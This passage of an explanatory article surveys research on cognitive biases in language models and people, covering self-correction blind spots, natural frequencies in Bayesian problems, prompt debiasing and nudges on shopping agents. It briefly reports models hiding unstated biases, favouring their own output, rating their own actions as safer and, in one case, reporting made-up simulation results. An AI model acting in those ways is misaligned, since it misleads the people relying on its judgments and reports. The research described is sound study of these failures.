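To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one of the Gemma models to favour or penalise certain factors. The search detected 85 percent of the biases that the model had to hide and correctly excluded all those it had to state openly. The individual effects are less certain, since about a third have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero. The definition of bias covers any unstated influence, whether or not it is fair. For example, an admissions officer might reasonably care about a student's English, though a lender may have no good reason to care about tone.

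### What a model's self-ratings mean

Researchers have also given models questionnaires based on the human bias blind spot. Bentley, Evans and Naughtin (2025), in *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us*, used one to study social bias. Both models and human participants rated people with less education, money or status more negatively, and the pattern was stronger in models. The human participants were even less likely to recognise this bias in AI than in themselves.

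A pattern in a model's ratings of other people is direct evidence of bias, because those ratings are themselves judgments. The model's rating of itself is a claim about how it would answer other questions, which can only be checked against those answers. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with social stereotypes. Models passed tests that asked about bias openly but showed bias on indirect tests.

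Habits of answering can also distort self-ratings. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) found that older models shifted their answers on a personality questionnaire towards what people consider desirable, GPT-4 by 1.20 human standard deviations. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. A model that answers "no" to "Do you show this bias?" may therefore only be showing that tendency. Answers can also change over time. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji told Social Science Space that she asked a chatbot about its implicit biases twice, a month apart, and received completely different replies.

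The questionnaire explanation of the human blind spot applies even more clearly to models. An item that begins "Psychologists have claimed that some people show..." is about people, so a language model may give itself a low rating because of the wording. That rating may even be correct, since Kraishan found that models don't share all human biases.

In a better test, a researcher would ask a model to predict how far its estimate would move if a random number in the question were 65 instead of 10, then run both versions in fresh contexts. The difference between the predicted and actual shifts would measure how well the model can report its own bias. Asking it to predict another model's shift as well would show whether it makes larger errors about itself.

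### Correcting and judging its own output

In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, with no outside feedback. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tested this on six families of older models and found that they overrated their own output. The revisions made the text more fluent but did not necessarily improve what the task required, such as translation quality. Larger models were less prone to this bias, and outside feedback reduced it considerably.

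A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it does not use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The score is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the error in the user's message)

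A model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error and 20 percent of the time after its own has a blind spot score of 0.75. Fourteen models without reasoning training averaged 0.645. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent, so the models could often correct these errors but did not start doing so on their own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

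Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Typical fine-tuning examples contain almost no cases of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

The resemblance to the human blind spot is loose. A model addresses an error in the user's message in a new reply, but has to correct its own error after its answer seems finished. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't show whether "Wait" makes models abandon correct answers, a risk that "Could you be wrong?" also carries.

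The planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Models often miss an error in someone else's text if they would make the same error themselves.

A related problem is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output when judging. Labels seem to have little effect, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rarely followed the label when Sumita and colleagues marked one of two answers as the model's own. Style may matter more. *Pride and Prejudice* found that models favour text in their own style, and Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models chose items with model-written descriptions more often than people did. Hiding the author's name would therefore not be enough to make a model a neutral judge of its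 own work. Authorship can still affect how models judge risk. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* found that models rated actions they had apparently just taken as less risky than the same actions attributed to another model.

### Rerunning the case

The advice from human research that carries over best is to judge bias by behaviour instead of introspection. It holds whichever explanation of the blind spot is right, and a model's written reasons are no more reliable than a person's memory of their thoughts. Reasoning training does not seem to solve this problem. It nearly removed the blind spot that Tsui measured, but Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unverbalized biases in QwQ-32B's loan decisions as in those of a similar model without that training.

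The advice is also much easier to follow with a model, because a user can clear its context. With a human loan officer, an auditor can at best find a pattern across many decisions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one can measure a model's bias in a single case by removing the biasing detail and running the case again. If the model samples its answers, this takes many runs of each version.

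A model can also receive a record of its own behaviour. *B-score* showed models their earlier answers to the same question, and their answers became less biased when the question called for a random choice. For example, a model that favours the number 7 can see that it has already picked 7 several times. Seeing the record may only lead the model to avoid repeats within that conversation. Its weights have not changed, so it would probably pick 7 again in a new one.

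Rerunning a case requires someone to guess which detail to change, and the search by Arcuschin and colleagues can test only factors that a language model or a person thinks of. Rerunning also works only for biases that depend on a removable cue. Overconfidence has no such cue, so detecting it requires questions with known answers.

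## Natural frequencies and the format of a problem

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to a number needed to solve the problem, so there is no biasing cue to delete. The best-known remedy, a form of what Fischhoff called restructuring, presents the same facts differently.

### The screening problem in two formats

The standard example is about breast cancer. Of the women who attend a routine screening, 1 percent have cancer (the base rate). A woman with cancer has an 80 percent chance of a positive mammogram (the hit rate), and a woman without cancer has a 9.6 percent chance of one (the false-positive rate). If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Bayes' rule divides the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

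(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 0.078

The answer is 7.8 percent. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites an earlier report in which 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70 and 80 percent. An answer of 75 percent would be right if about 26 percent of the women, rather than 1 percent, had cancer.

Natural frequencies are counts of cases from one sample that keep the base rate visible. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive. The answer is the share of positive tests that come from women with cancer:

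8 ÷ (8 + 95) = 8 ÷ 103 ≈ 0.078

With percentages, the solver has to subtract the base rate from 1, multiply twice, add the results and divide, all with fractions. The solver who is given counts needs only one addition and one division, with whole numbers. The calculation no longer needs the base rate, because the groups of 10 and 990 already reflect it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that ignoring the base rate is then perfectly rational. The format makes base-rate neglect harmless, but it doesn't teach anyone to use base rates.

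Counts alone don't have this effect. Suppose the problem says that 1 in 100 women has cancer, that 80 of 100 women with cancer test positive, and that 96 of 1,000 women without cancer do. Each count comes from a separate sample, so the solver can't just add the 80 and the 96 and still has to do the multiplications. Researchers call counts like these normalised frequencies.

### Accuracy in each format

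Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The researchers wrote four versions of each of 15 problems. The versions used either percentages or natural frequencies, and gave either three numbers or only the two needed for the answer. Every student attempted each problem in two versions, about a week apart. A solution counted as correct only if the answer was exact and the student's notes showed a valid method, which excluded lucky guesses.

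| Version | Numbers in the screening problem | Correct solutions, all 15 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, three numbers | 1% have cancer; 80% of these and 9.6% of the others test positive | 16 |
| Percentages, two numbers | 10.3% test positive; 0.8% have cancer and test positive | 28 |
| Natural frequencies, three numbers | 10 of 1,000 have cancer; 8 of these 10 and 95 of the other 990 test positive | 46 |
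| Natural frequencies, two numbers | 103 of 1,000 test positive; 8 of 1,000 have cancer and test positive | 50 |

Saving steps explains only part of the gain. Students did better on the shorter percentage version than on the longer one, but they solved the three-number frequency version far more often than the two-number percentage version, even though it needs an addition as well as a division. However, the question was also different in the frequency versions. Students had to say how many women in a new sample would have cancer, and the answer blank read "___ out of ___", which hints that the answer is one count divided by another.

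In a second study, 15 other students worked on problems that used only percentages. Half of the problems gave the chances for a single person, and half gave the share of a group, such as "80% of women with breast cancer". The students got 66 correct answers with the first wording and 60 with the second, out of about 540 attempts at each. Describing groups is therefore not enough to improve answers if the numbers are still percentages.

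Natural frequencies have helped professionals too. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes a test on colon cancer screening in which the right answer was about 5 percent. With percentages, the answers of 24 experienced physicians ranged from 1 to 99 percent. With natural frequencies, 16 of another 24 found the right answer. People can also learn to convert percentages into counts themselves. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21 percent of 160 gynaecologists solved a mammogram problem in percentages, and 87 percent could solve one after training in this conversion.

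The average effect is smaller than these results suggest. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found that 24 percent of people solved problems presented in natural frequencies, compared with 4 percent for percentages. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* found that many participants still failed because they converted the counts back into percentages and then failed at the harder calculation.

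### Numeracy and wording

Chapman and Liu (2009) tested whether natural frequencies help everyone equally. They gave 346 college students one problem in percentages, one in natural frequencies, and an 11-question test of numeracy, the ability to handle basic numbers and probabilities. Hardly any students solved the percentage version, whatever their numeracy. Natural frequencies helped both low and high scorers, but mainly the high scorers. In a problem about drunk drivers, the right answer was that 55 of 555 drunken trips end in an accident. A common wrong answer was 55 of 10,000, which compares the accidents with all trips instead of only the drunken ones.

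Wording also matters. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments on medical screening problems with 4,909 British adults. The standard wording came from earlier research and contained sentences such as "12 of every 15 such women will have a positive result". The improved wording named the group each time, replaced long conditional sentences, and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", a cue to add the two counts. The question also followed the order of the answer blank.

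With the standard wording, only 1 to 4 percent of people solved the natural-frequency problems, hardly more than when the problems used percentages. In the six experiments that tested the improved wording by itself, 10 to 28 percent solved them. But the improved wording was not enough when the format was poor. When Sirota and colleagues used it with normalised frequencies, 4 percent of people found the answer, compared with 23 percent for natural frequencies in the same experiment. Arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle, since 87 percent of participants in another experiment solved an arithmetic problem.

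The problem in the first experiment described a poor genetic test for diabetes. The base rate was 1 percent, and a positive result raised the probability only to 1.9 percent. The typical answer was off by 53 points with percentages and by 1.2 points with natural frequencies in the standard wording, although fewer people in the natural-frequency group had the right answer. At least 70 of the 198 people in that group had repeated the base rate, which happened to be close to the right answer. Measuring only the size of the errors would have made natural frequencies look very successful, when one mistake had largely replaced another.

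### Adapted minds or visible sets

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explain the effect by evolution. For most of human history, they argue, people learned about risks by encountering cases one at a time, and percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. They imagine a physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a new disease. To estimate how likely someone with a certain symptom is to have the disease, she only needs to remember that 8 people with the symptom had the disease and 95 did not. A mind that evolved to use such counts could look incompetent when given percentages, much as a pocket calculator would fail if someone entered binary numbers.

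The rival explanation is that natural frequencies make nested sets visible. The 8 women with cancer are part of the 103 who test positive, who are part of the 1,000 screened. On this view, any format that shows how the groups are nested should help, whether or not it uses counts of real cases. Sirota and colleagues cite an experiment by Girotto and Gonzalez (2001) in which people reasoned better about one person's "chances" when the chances had the same nested structure.

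The failure of normalised frequencies doesn't favour the nested-sets account, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's theory also predicts it. Their theory was always about counts from a single sample. Chapman and Liu think their result raises doubts about the evolutionary account, since evolution shapes a species and natural frequencies helped mainly numerate people. This objection is fairly weak, because someone could have an evolved talent for tallying cases and still need schooling to use it on a written problem. Sirota and colleagues note that people update their beliefs well when they see the cases one after another, though participants in those experiments often received feedback too.

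The practical disagreement is small. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes a general consensus that making the nested sets clear helps. A review of physicians' errors, *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, attributes them mainly to how people picture the problem's structure, and much less to the calculation.

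### What the format could change in a model

The dispute matters more for language models because the explanations lead to different predictions. If natural frequencies help people only because their ancestors evolved to reason from counted cases, they should not help a model, which has no such ancestors, unless its training text contains more problems solved that way. If they help by saving steps, they should help a model that has to answer at once and can't write down intermediate results. If they help by showing which group each number refers to, they should help whenever the model might misread the problem, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

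A model that writes out a chain of thought can apply Bayes' rule step by step, so it gains little from a format that saves three or four steps. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show how much difference this ability makes. They invented classes of proteins with made-up names, so that no model could know them from its training. Each problem stated the starting probability of eight classes and all the probabilities needed to interpret six possible experiments. The model chose experiments one by one and, after each result, gave a probability for every class. Filbry and colleagues compared these probabilities with the exact answers from Bayes' rule.

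Five models first gave probabilities without any reasoning, and all five drifted far from the exact answers after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 points lower, on average, than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the right class as the most likely but gave it too much or too little probability. Three of these models could also reason before answering, and when they did, their error fell almost to zero. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

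Reasoning alone was not enough for a harder version of the problem, in which no formula gives the exact answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose simulation as the method, but it had no way to run one and reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation, and its answers matched the ideal reasoner's. This follows Fischhoff's advice to replace the judge with a formula, except that the model wrote the replacement itself.

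### Evidence from older models

Base-rate neglect was hard to find in some earlier tests. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, gave GPT-4 and an early Gemini model short medical cases designed to reveal ten biases. Most of the biases appeared, often more strongly than in practising clinicians. The exception was base-rate neglect, which did not appear in a case about a positive viral screening test. The models corrected for false positives in 94 percent of answers to one version of the case and 93 percent to the other. This result comes from a single case, and Huang and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

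The September 2026 paper by Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old models by then, with people. The scenarios involve gender and jobs, but the part that matters here is a test of updating. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji then applied Bayes' rule to the model's own numbers. The second estimates came close to the calculated ones, as people's did. (The "hypocrisy" is that people and models condemned someone else for the same kind of inference.)

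This is weak evidence that the models use base rates. In at least 99 percent of runs, they produced the answer that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and Bayes' rule gives 100 percent whatever the base rate, so a model that did not use the base rate at all would still be scored as fully correct.

Claude's answers depended on the order of the questions. When it first stated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its final estimates were exactly 100 percent, the answer that followed from its own numbers. When that question came last, its typical estimate was 95 percent. The order also affected GPT-4o's answers, and it affected people's answers less. This fits the idea that a model reasons more exactly once the parts of the calculation are in its context.

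In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of connected events. When they asked in separate conversations, most models gave inconsistent answers in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10 percent. The parts of one problem belong in the same conversation, though different test problems need separate ones.

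### An instruction to use natural frequencies

Araya (2025) tried the human remedy directly in a small test, reported in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*. For the test, Araya wrote a children's puzzle about a card hidden in one of three books. The card is next to the cat 90 percent of the time. When it is, the cat falsely denies it 20 percent of the time, and when it isn't, the cat falsely says it is 10 percent of the time. The cat says that the card is not next to it. Out of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat denies it in 18 of those. The card is elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. The card is therefore next to the cat in 18 of the 27 cases where the cat denies it, so the best guess is book 3, the one beside the cat.

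Araya gave the puzzle to Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 in February 2025. Without further instructions, DeepSeek chose the right book by using Bayes' rule, o3-mini chose wrongly, and Gemini was right once and wrong once, with bad reasoning both times. When Araya added a request to consider Gigerenzer's natural frequencies strategy, all three models chose book 3, but only o3-mini reasoned soundly. Gemini mostly relied on the 90 percent, and DeepSeek calculated a probability of 50 percent instead of 67. DeepSeek kept returning to percentages and decimals, like the people who convert counts back into percentages.

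The gain from one or two right answers to three could easily be chance, since Araya ran the new prompt once per model. A model could also get the puzzle right while ignoring the cat, because the base rate alone favours book 3. The prompt ended by asking whether book 3 was correct, so a sycophantic model could be right just by agreeing. In the human experiments, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people the finished counts, but Araya's models had to calculate them, which takes the multiplications that the format is supposed to save.

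### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested current models on the same problems in percentages and in natural frequencies, with and without chain of thought. Huang and colleagues write in passing that natural frequencies reduce base-rate neglect in language models, but they cite an older paper and did not test the claim. The results so far support a prediction about where the format should matter.

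| How the model answers | Numbers clearly labelled | Numbers scattered through prose |
|---|---|---|
| At once, without written steps | Large benefit from saving steps | Largest benefit |
| With chain of thought or code | Little or no benefit | Some benefit, from showing which group each number describes |

The lower right cell is the most relevant to real documents. Suppose a report contains the sentence "the false-positive rate was 9.6 percent". If this means that 9.6 percent of women without cancer test positive, the answer to the screening problem is 7.8 percent, but a reader who takes it to mean that 9.6 percent of positive results are false will answer 90.4 percent. A model can make this mistake even if its arithmetic is correct. The wording "95 of the 990 women without cancer tested positive" prevents the misreading, and this may be the main use of natural frequencies for a model that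 can calculate.

To test the prediction, a team could write new screening problems with varied numbers and present each in percentages, normalised frequencies and natural frequencies. Each version would appear both as a labelled list and inside a long document, and the team would run both with reasoning off and on. The question should have the same form throughout, unlike in the original experiments. The normalised frequencies would show whether counts help a model even when they don't shorten the calculation. The correct answers should be far from both the base rate and the hit rate, so that a model can't seem to have reasoned when it has only repeated one of those numbers.

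Such a test would measure accuracy rather than base-rate neglect. A model can solve a problem stated in natural frequencies without using the base rate, so a right answer doesn't show whether it would use a base rate elsewhere. To find out, the team has to state the problem in percentages, change only the base rate and check whether the answer changes as much as Bayes' rule requires. The same check would apply to models fine-tuned to update their beliefs better.

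Changing a problem's format cannot supply a missing base rate. AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT outperforms clinicians in post-negative test disease probability* describes a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4 and clinicians had to estimate the starting probabilities for five medical cases themselves. GPT-4 made smaller errors than the clinicians after a negative test result in all five. But in one case, about bacteria in the urine of a patient without symptoms, GPT-4's typical starting estimate was 26 percent and its average error was also about 26 percentage points, so nearly the whole estimate was error. Rewriting 26 percent as 260 of 1,000 patients would have made the calculation easier but would not have made the answer more accurate.

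## Changing the conditions of the decision

Natural frequencies change only how the numbers are presented. A designer can also change which facts people see, the order in which they see them, and what happens if they do nothing. Psychologists call this choice architecture. People may remain as biased as before, but their bias has less chance to affect the decision.

### Defaults, checklists and formulas

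A default is the option that takes effect unless someone chooses another. Soll and colleagues report that enrolling employees in a retirement plan by default, while letting them opt out, can raise enrolment by as much as 37 percentage points. Defaults work because people put off decisions, experience giving up the default as a loss, and take it as advice. For the same reasons, people can stay with a default that is a bad option.

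Defaults can also discourage the behavior they are meant to encourage. In one trial, people overdue for a colonoscopy received either a letter with an appointment already scheduled or a reminder suggesting that they call to arrange one. Of those given an appointment, 63 percent had the test, compared with 85 percent of those sent the reminder. Soll and colleagues suspect that people resented having such an unpleasant appointment made for them.

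Other changes affect what people consider before deciding. A checklist makes them less likely to forget a step under stress. An examiner who marks papers without names cannot favour a student they know. Interviewers who score each skill separately before giving an overall rating are less likely to let a good first impression influence the other scores. Kahneman calls such precautions decision hygiene, comparing them to handwashing, because they prevent errors without anyone knowing which ones.

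People can leave the final judgment to a formula. According to Soll and colleagues, formulas that add up the relevant factors beat expert judgment in a wide range of settings, even when every factor has the same weight. A formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments can also beat that expert, because it always uses the same weights and so removes noise. People can still supply the inputs, as in the Apgar test, where medical staff rate several signs of a newborn's health and add up the ratings. But a formula can't account for a factor that nobody included, and it may fail when circumstances change.

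### A review of 100 experiments

It is unclear whether changing the conditions of a decision, known as choice architecture, works better than training or warning the person making it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 62 tested choice architecture, 32 tested training, warnings or feedback, and 6 combined the two approaches. The experiments covered more than 40 biases, and both approaches reduced biases in every category, but no experiment compared the two directly.

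Comparing results across separate experiments is a poor substitute for testing both approaches in the same one. The choice architecture experiments had 2,254 participants on average, compared with 232 for those on training, warnings or feedback, and a larger share of them were field experiments (35 percent compared with 16 percent). The two sets of experiments may also measure success differently. An experiment on defaults can count how many people end up with the recommended option, but that doesn't measure whether anyone's judgment improved.

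Fasolo and colleagues expect choice architecture to suit simple, stable decisions in which someone already knows the better option, and training to suit new or complex decisions in which nobody does. This is plausible, but they offer it as a proposal for researchers to test. They also found no experiment that tested whether the effects of choice architecture last in organisations.

### Deleting or rewording a cue

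The prompt is most of a language model's environment, and a developer can change every word of it. The simplest change is to delete the biasing cue. If two versions of a question differ only in a random number, 10 in one and 65 in the other, deleting the number makes the prompts identical, so the anchor can no longer cause the answers to differ. Warning the model about the number does not guarantee this. However, any other number left in the prompt may still act as an anchor.

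Framing is harder to remove because every question has to be worded in some way. A developer can replace "Will you reject this student?" with "What is your decision, admit or reject?" In the disease problem, each programme's description can state both how many people would live and how many would die. These versions still have to put one option or outcome first, which may introduce an order effect.

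### Balancing the order of options

Suppose a model scores two job candidates out of 100 and adds 10 points to whichever comes first. Without this bonus, it would give candidate A 70 and candidate B 74.

| Order | A's score | B's score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 70 | 74 | B |
| A first | 80 | 74 | A |
| B first | 70 | 84 | B |
| Average of both orders | 75 | 79 | B |

Each candidate gets the bonus in one of the two orders, so both averages are 5 points too high. B therefore leads by 4 points, as it would without the bonus. Four candidates can be arranged in 24 orders, but four orders are enough to cancel a position bonus if each candidate appears once in each place. Each average then rises by 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5 points. Using all 24 orders also balances how often each candidate comes just before or after each of the others.

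The developer doesn't need to know which position the model favours, which is useful because models differ. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of eight products, shuffled at random in a grid of two rows and four columns. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns, and Gemini the last two. They estimate that GPT-4.1 would choose a product in the top left corner almost nine times as often as an identical one in the bottom right.

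Subtracting a fixed bonus for first place would therefore be wrong for some models, and it could go out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. Telling models to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect, and such instructions also failed in the tests by Sumita and colleagues.

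Averaging over both orders does not cancel the bonus for coming first if some options get a larger bonus than others. Suppose A would score 70 in second place and gains 14 points from coming first, while B would score 74 and gains 2. The averages are then 77 for A and 75 for B, so the weaker candidate wins. The upper limit of the scale can also make bonuses unequal, because a candidate who already has 96 points out of 100 can gain only 4. A developer can detect unequal bonuses by comparing each candidate's scores in the two positions, but this doesn't show which position gives the fairer result. Allouah and colleagues assumed in their calculations that the bonus was the same for every product, so their estimates don't show how common this problem is.

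The developer also loses information if the model names a winner without giving scores. With the scores in the table, the model would pick A in one order and B in the other, which looks like a tie even though B is better by 4 points. The choices agree only when one candidate's lead is larger than the bonus. The developer can ask for scores, or treat a split as a sign that the decision needs closer review.

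Each order also needs a fresh context, because a model that can see its first answer may repeat it instead of judging the applications again. Balancing corrects only for the effect of order, so if the model prefers longer applications wherever they appear, that preference will remain in the average.

### Separate contexts and outside calculation

Reading each application in a fresh context prevents a model from anchoring on its earlier decisions, which served as the anchor in the admissions experiment by Echterhoff and colleagues. A developer can also split a single application between two runs, one that sees only the essay and another that sees only the exam results, so that a brilliant essay cannot raise the score for mathematics.

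Splitting removes comparisons that may be useful. Fasolo and colleagues describe a hiring experiment in which recruiters who saw several candidates together focused more on individual performance and showed less gender bias than those who saw candidates one at a time. The tests by Filbry and colleagues showed that connected parts of a calculation should also stay together.

Once the model has scored the parts, software can combine the scores. For example, the model could rate an essay and a reference from 1 to 5, and a program could add these ratings to the exam results using fixed weights. This removes arithmetic errors and stops the weights from changing between applicants, but it leaves any bias in the ratings. Similarly, a calculator can apply Bayes' rule, but the result will be wrong if the model misreads which group a percentage describes.

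### Models that rewrite their own prompts

Editing every prompt by hand is slow, so Echterhoff and colleagues tested whether a model could do it. In self-help, a method in their BiasBuster framework, the model rewrites a prompt so that "a reviewer would not be biased by cognitive bias" and then answers the new version. They compared this with a general warning to be mindful of cognitive bias.

The table shows their results for framing. Each figure is the admission rate when the model was asked whether to admit a student, minus the admission rate when it was asked whether to reject the student. A model unaffected by framing would score 0.

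| Model | Original prompt (points) | With warning (points) | Rewritten prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +16.5 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| GPT-4 | −40.5 | −47.0 | −1.0 |
| Llama 2, larger version | −6.0 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| Llama 2, smaller version | +0.2 | −5.8 | +6.7 |

Rewriting the prompts almost eliminated GPT-4's very large framing effect, while the warning made it slightly worse. The other models did no better with rewriting than with the warning. For GPT-3.5, this may be partly because it left loaded wording in 17.2 percent of the prompts it rewrote, compared with 2.7 percent for GPT-4. Leftover wording can't explain the Llama models' results, since they left it in at most 1.4 percent of their prompts.

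The scores also don't show how much the decisions changed. The smaller Llama model had almost no framing effect at first because it rejected nearly everyone. With the rewritten prompts, it admitted 46 percent of students under one framing and 40 percent under the other. The students were invented and there was no correct decision for any of them, so Echterhoff and colleagues could measure consistency but not accuracy.

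Self-help worked differently for anchoring, because the cue was the sequence of earlier decisions. The model received all the students and its decisions together and could revise them. GPT-4 changed 17.5 percent of its decisions, but the Llama models changed 40 and 52 percent, which looks more like inconsistency than correction. Evaluating each student in a fresh context would have removed the sequence without asking the model to judge its own bias.

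### Removing several cues in turn

One rewrite may miss some cues when a prompt contains several. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, developed a method that repeats three steps:

1. The model splits the prompt into sentences and decides whether each one could bias the answer. If none could, it answers the question.
2. Otherwise, it names the likely biases and explains them.
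3. It rewrites the prompt to remove them, then checks the new version.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The tasks were classifying statements from US central bank meetings by their stance on monetary policy, answering yes-or-no questions about medical research, and answering legal questions about citizenship and licences. They added up to three cues favouring the wrong answer: that 70 percent of questions had that answer, that most people chose it, and that only wrongly choosing the other answer would be severely punished.

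The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the two GPT models when the prompt contained all three cues.

| Model and task | Original prompt | Warning | One rewrite | Repeated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, finance | 1.6 | 6.2 | 45.6 | 84.8 |
| GPT-3.5, medicine | 1.4 | 3.4 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5, law | 21.8 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o, finance | 19.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
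| GPT-4o, medicine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, law | 9.0 | 33.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 |

The repeated method had the highest accuracy for every model on every task when results were averaged over prompts with one cue and prompts with all three. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Naming the biases seems to help, since GPT-3.5's average accuracy on the finance task fell from 85.3 to 76.3 percent without that step.

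These experiments compare warning the judge with changing what the judge sees, a comparison that Fasolo and colleagues could not find in research on people. Changing the prompt usually worked much better than a warning. But the test favours deletion, because every added cue was misleading. Lyu and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the original questions without any cues, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy the method restored.

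### When the cue is useful evidence

Outside an experiment, a statement that 70 percent of cases have a certain answer may be a true base rate. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, both their method and a single rewrite deleted such a statement. If the base rate is true, deleting it makes the model neglect it. When the rest of the evidence favours neither answer, a model that uses the base rate will be right 70 percent of the time, while one that has to guess will be right half the time. A stated penalty can also be relevant. For example, a doctor should take into account that missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

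In a similar example from Echterhoff and colleagues, a professor is choosing a student for a laboratory and already works with one of the applicants, a summer intern there. GPT-4 removed the internship from the prompt as a source of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current arrangement. The prompt did not mention how well the student had done, but a professor would reasonably want to know that the student had worked there.

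Someone therefore has to decide which facts are irrelevant, and a model that misjudges a fact's relevance when answering a prompt may also misjudge it when editing the prompt. A safer procedure is to keep the original prompt, list each deletion and run both versions. If the answers differ, a person can decide whether the deleted fact should have mattered. A test of automatic rewriting should also include prompts in which a suspicious sentence is true and useful, and count how often the model keeps it.

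### Nudges on model agents

An agent is a model that acts for a user, for example by browsing websites and buying things. It may encounter nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer the decision without removing options or significantly changing incentives. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), eight models played a game designed for people. Players chose a basket of prizes and could spend points to see what each basket contained.

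In some games, players could accept a default, the basket with the most prizes. People chose that basket 51 percent of the time without the default and 88 percent with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time it was the default. The default was usually a good basket, so accepting it often helped, and GPT-4o Mini's average score rose from 143 points to 180. But when the game began with a suggestion to consider a randomly chosen basket, people took it 37 percent of the time and the models 62 to 99 percent. Every model earned less than people did in those games.

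A nudge designed to help people also helped some models. The game's creators used a mathematical model of human decisions to choose which prizes to reveal at the start. People averaged 174 points with these prizes revealed, compared with 163 when the revealed prizes were chosen at random. Cherep and colleagues found the same pattern of improvement in four of the eight models, and o3-mini reached 180.

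Newer models are still easy to steer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated online grocery shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and chose one of two products in each of six categories. The shop either preselected one product or labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and nudged half the agents towards each product, so if the nudges had no effect, the agents would choose the nudged product half the time.

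| Nudge | Chose the nudged product, reasoning off (%) | Chose the nudged product, high reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 49 |
| Preselected product | 92 | 86 |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96 | 98 |

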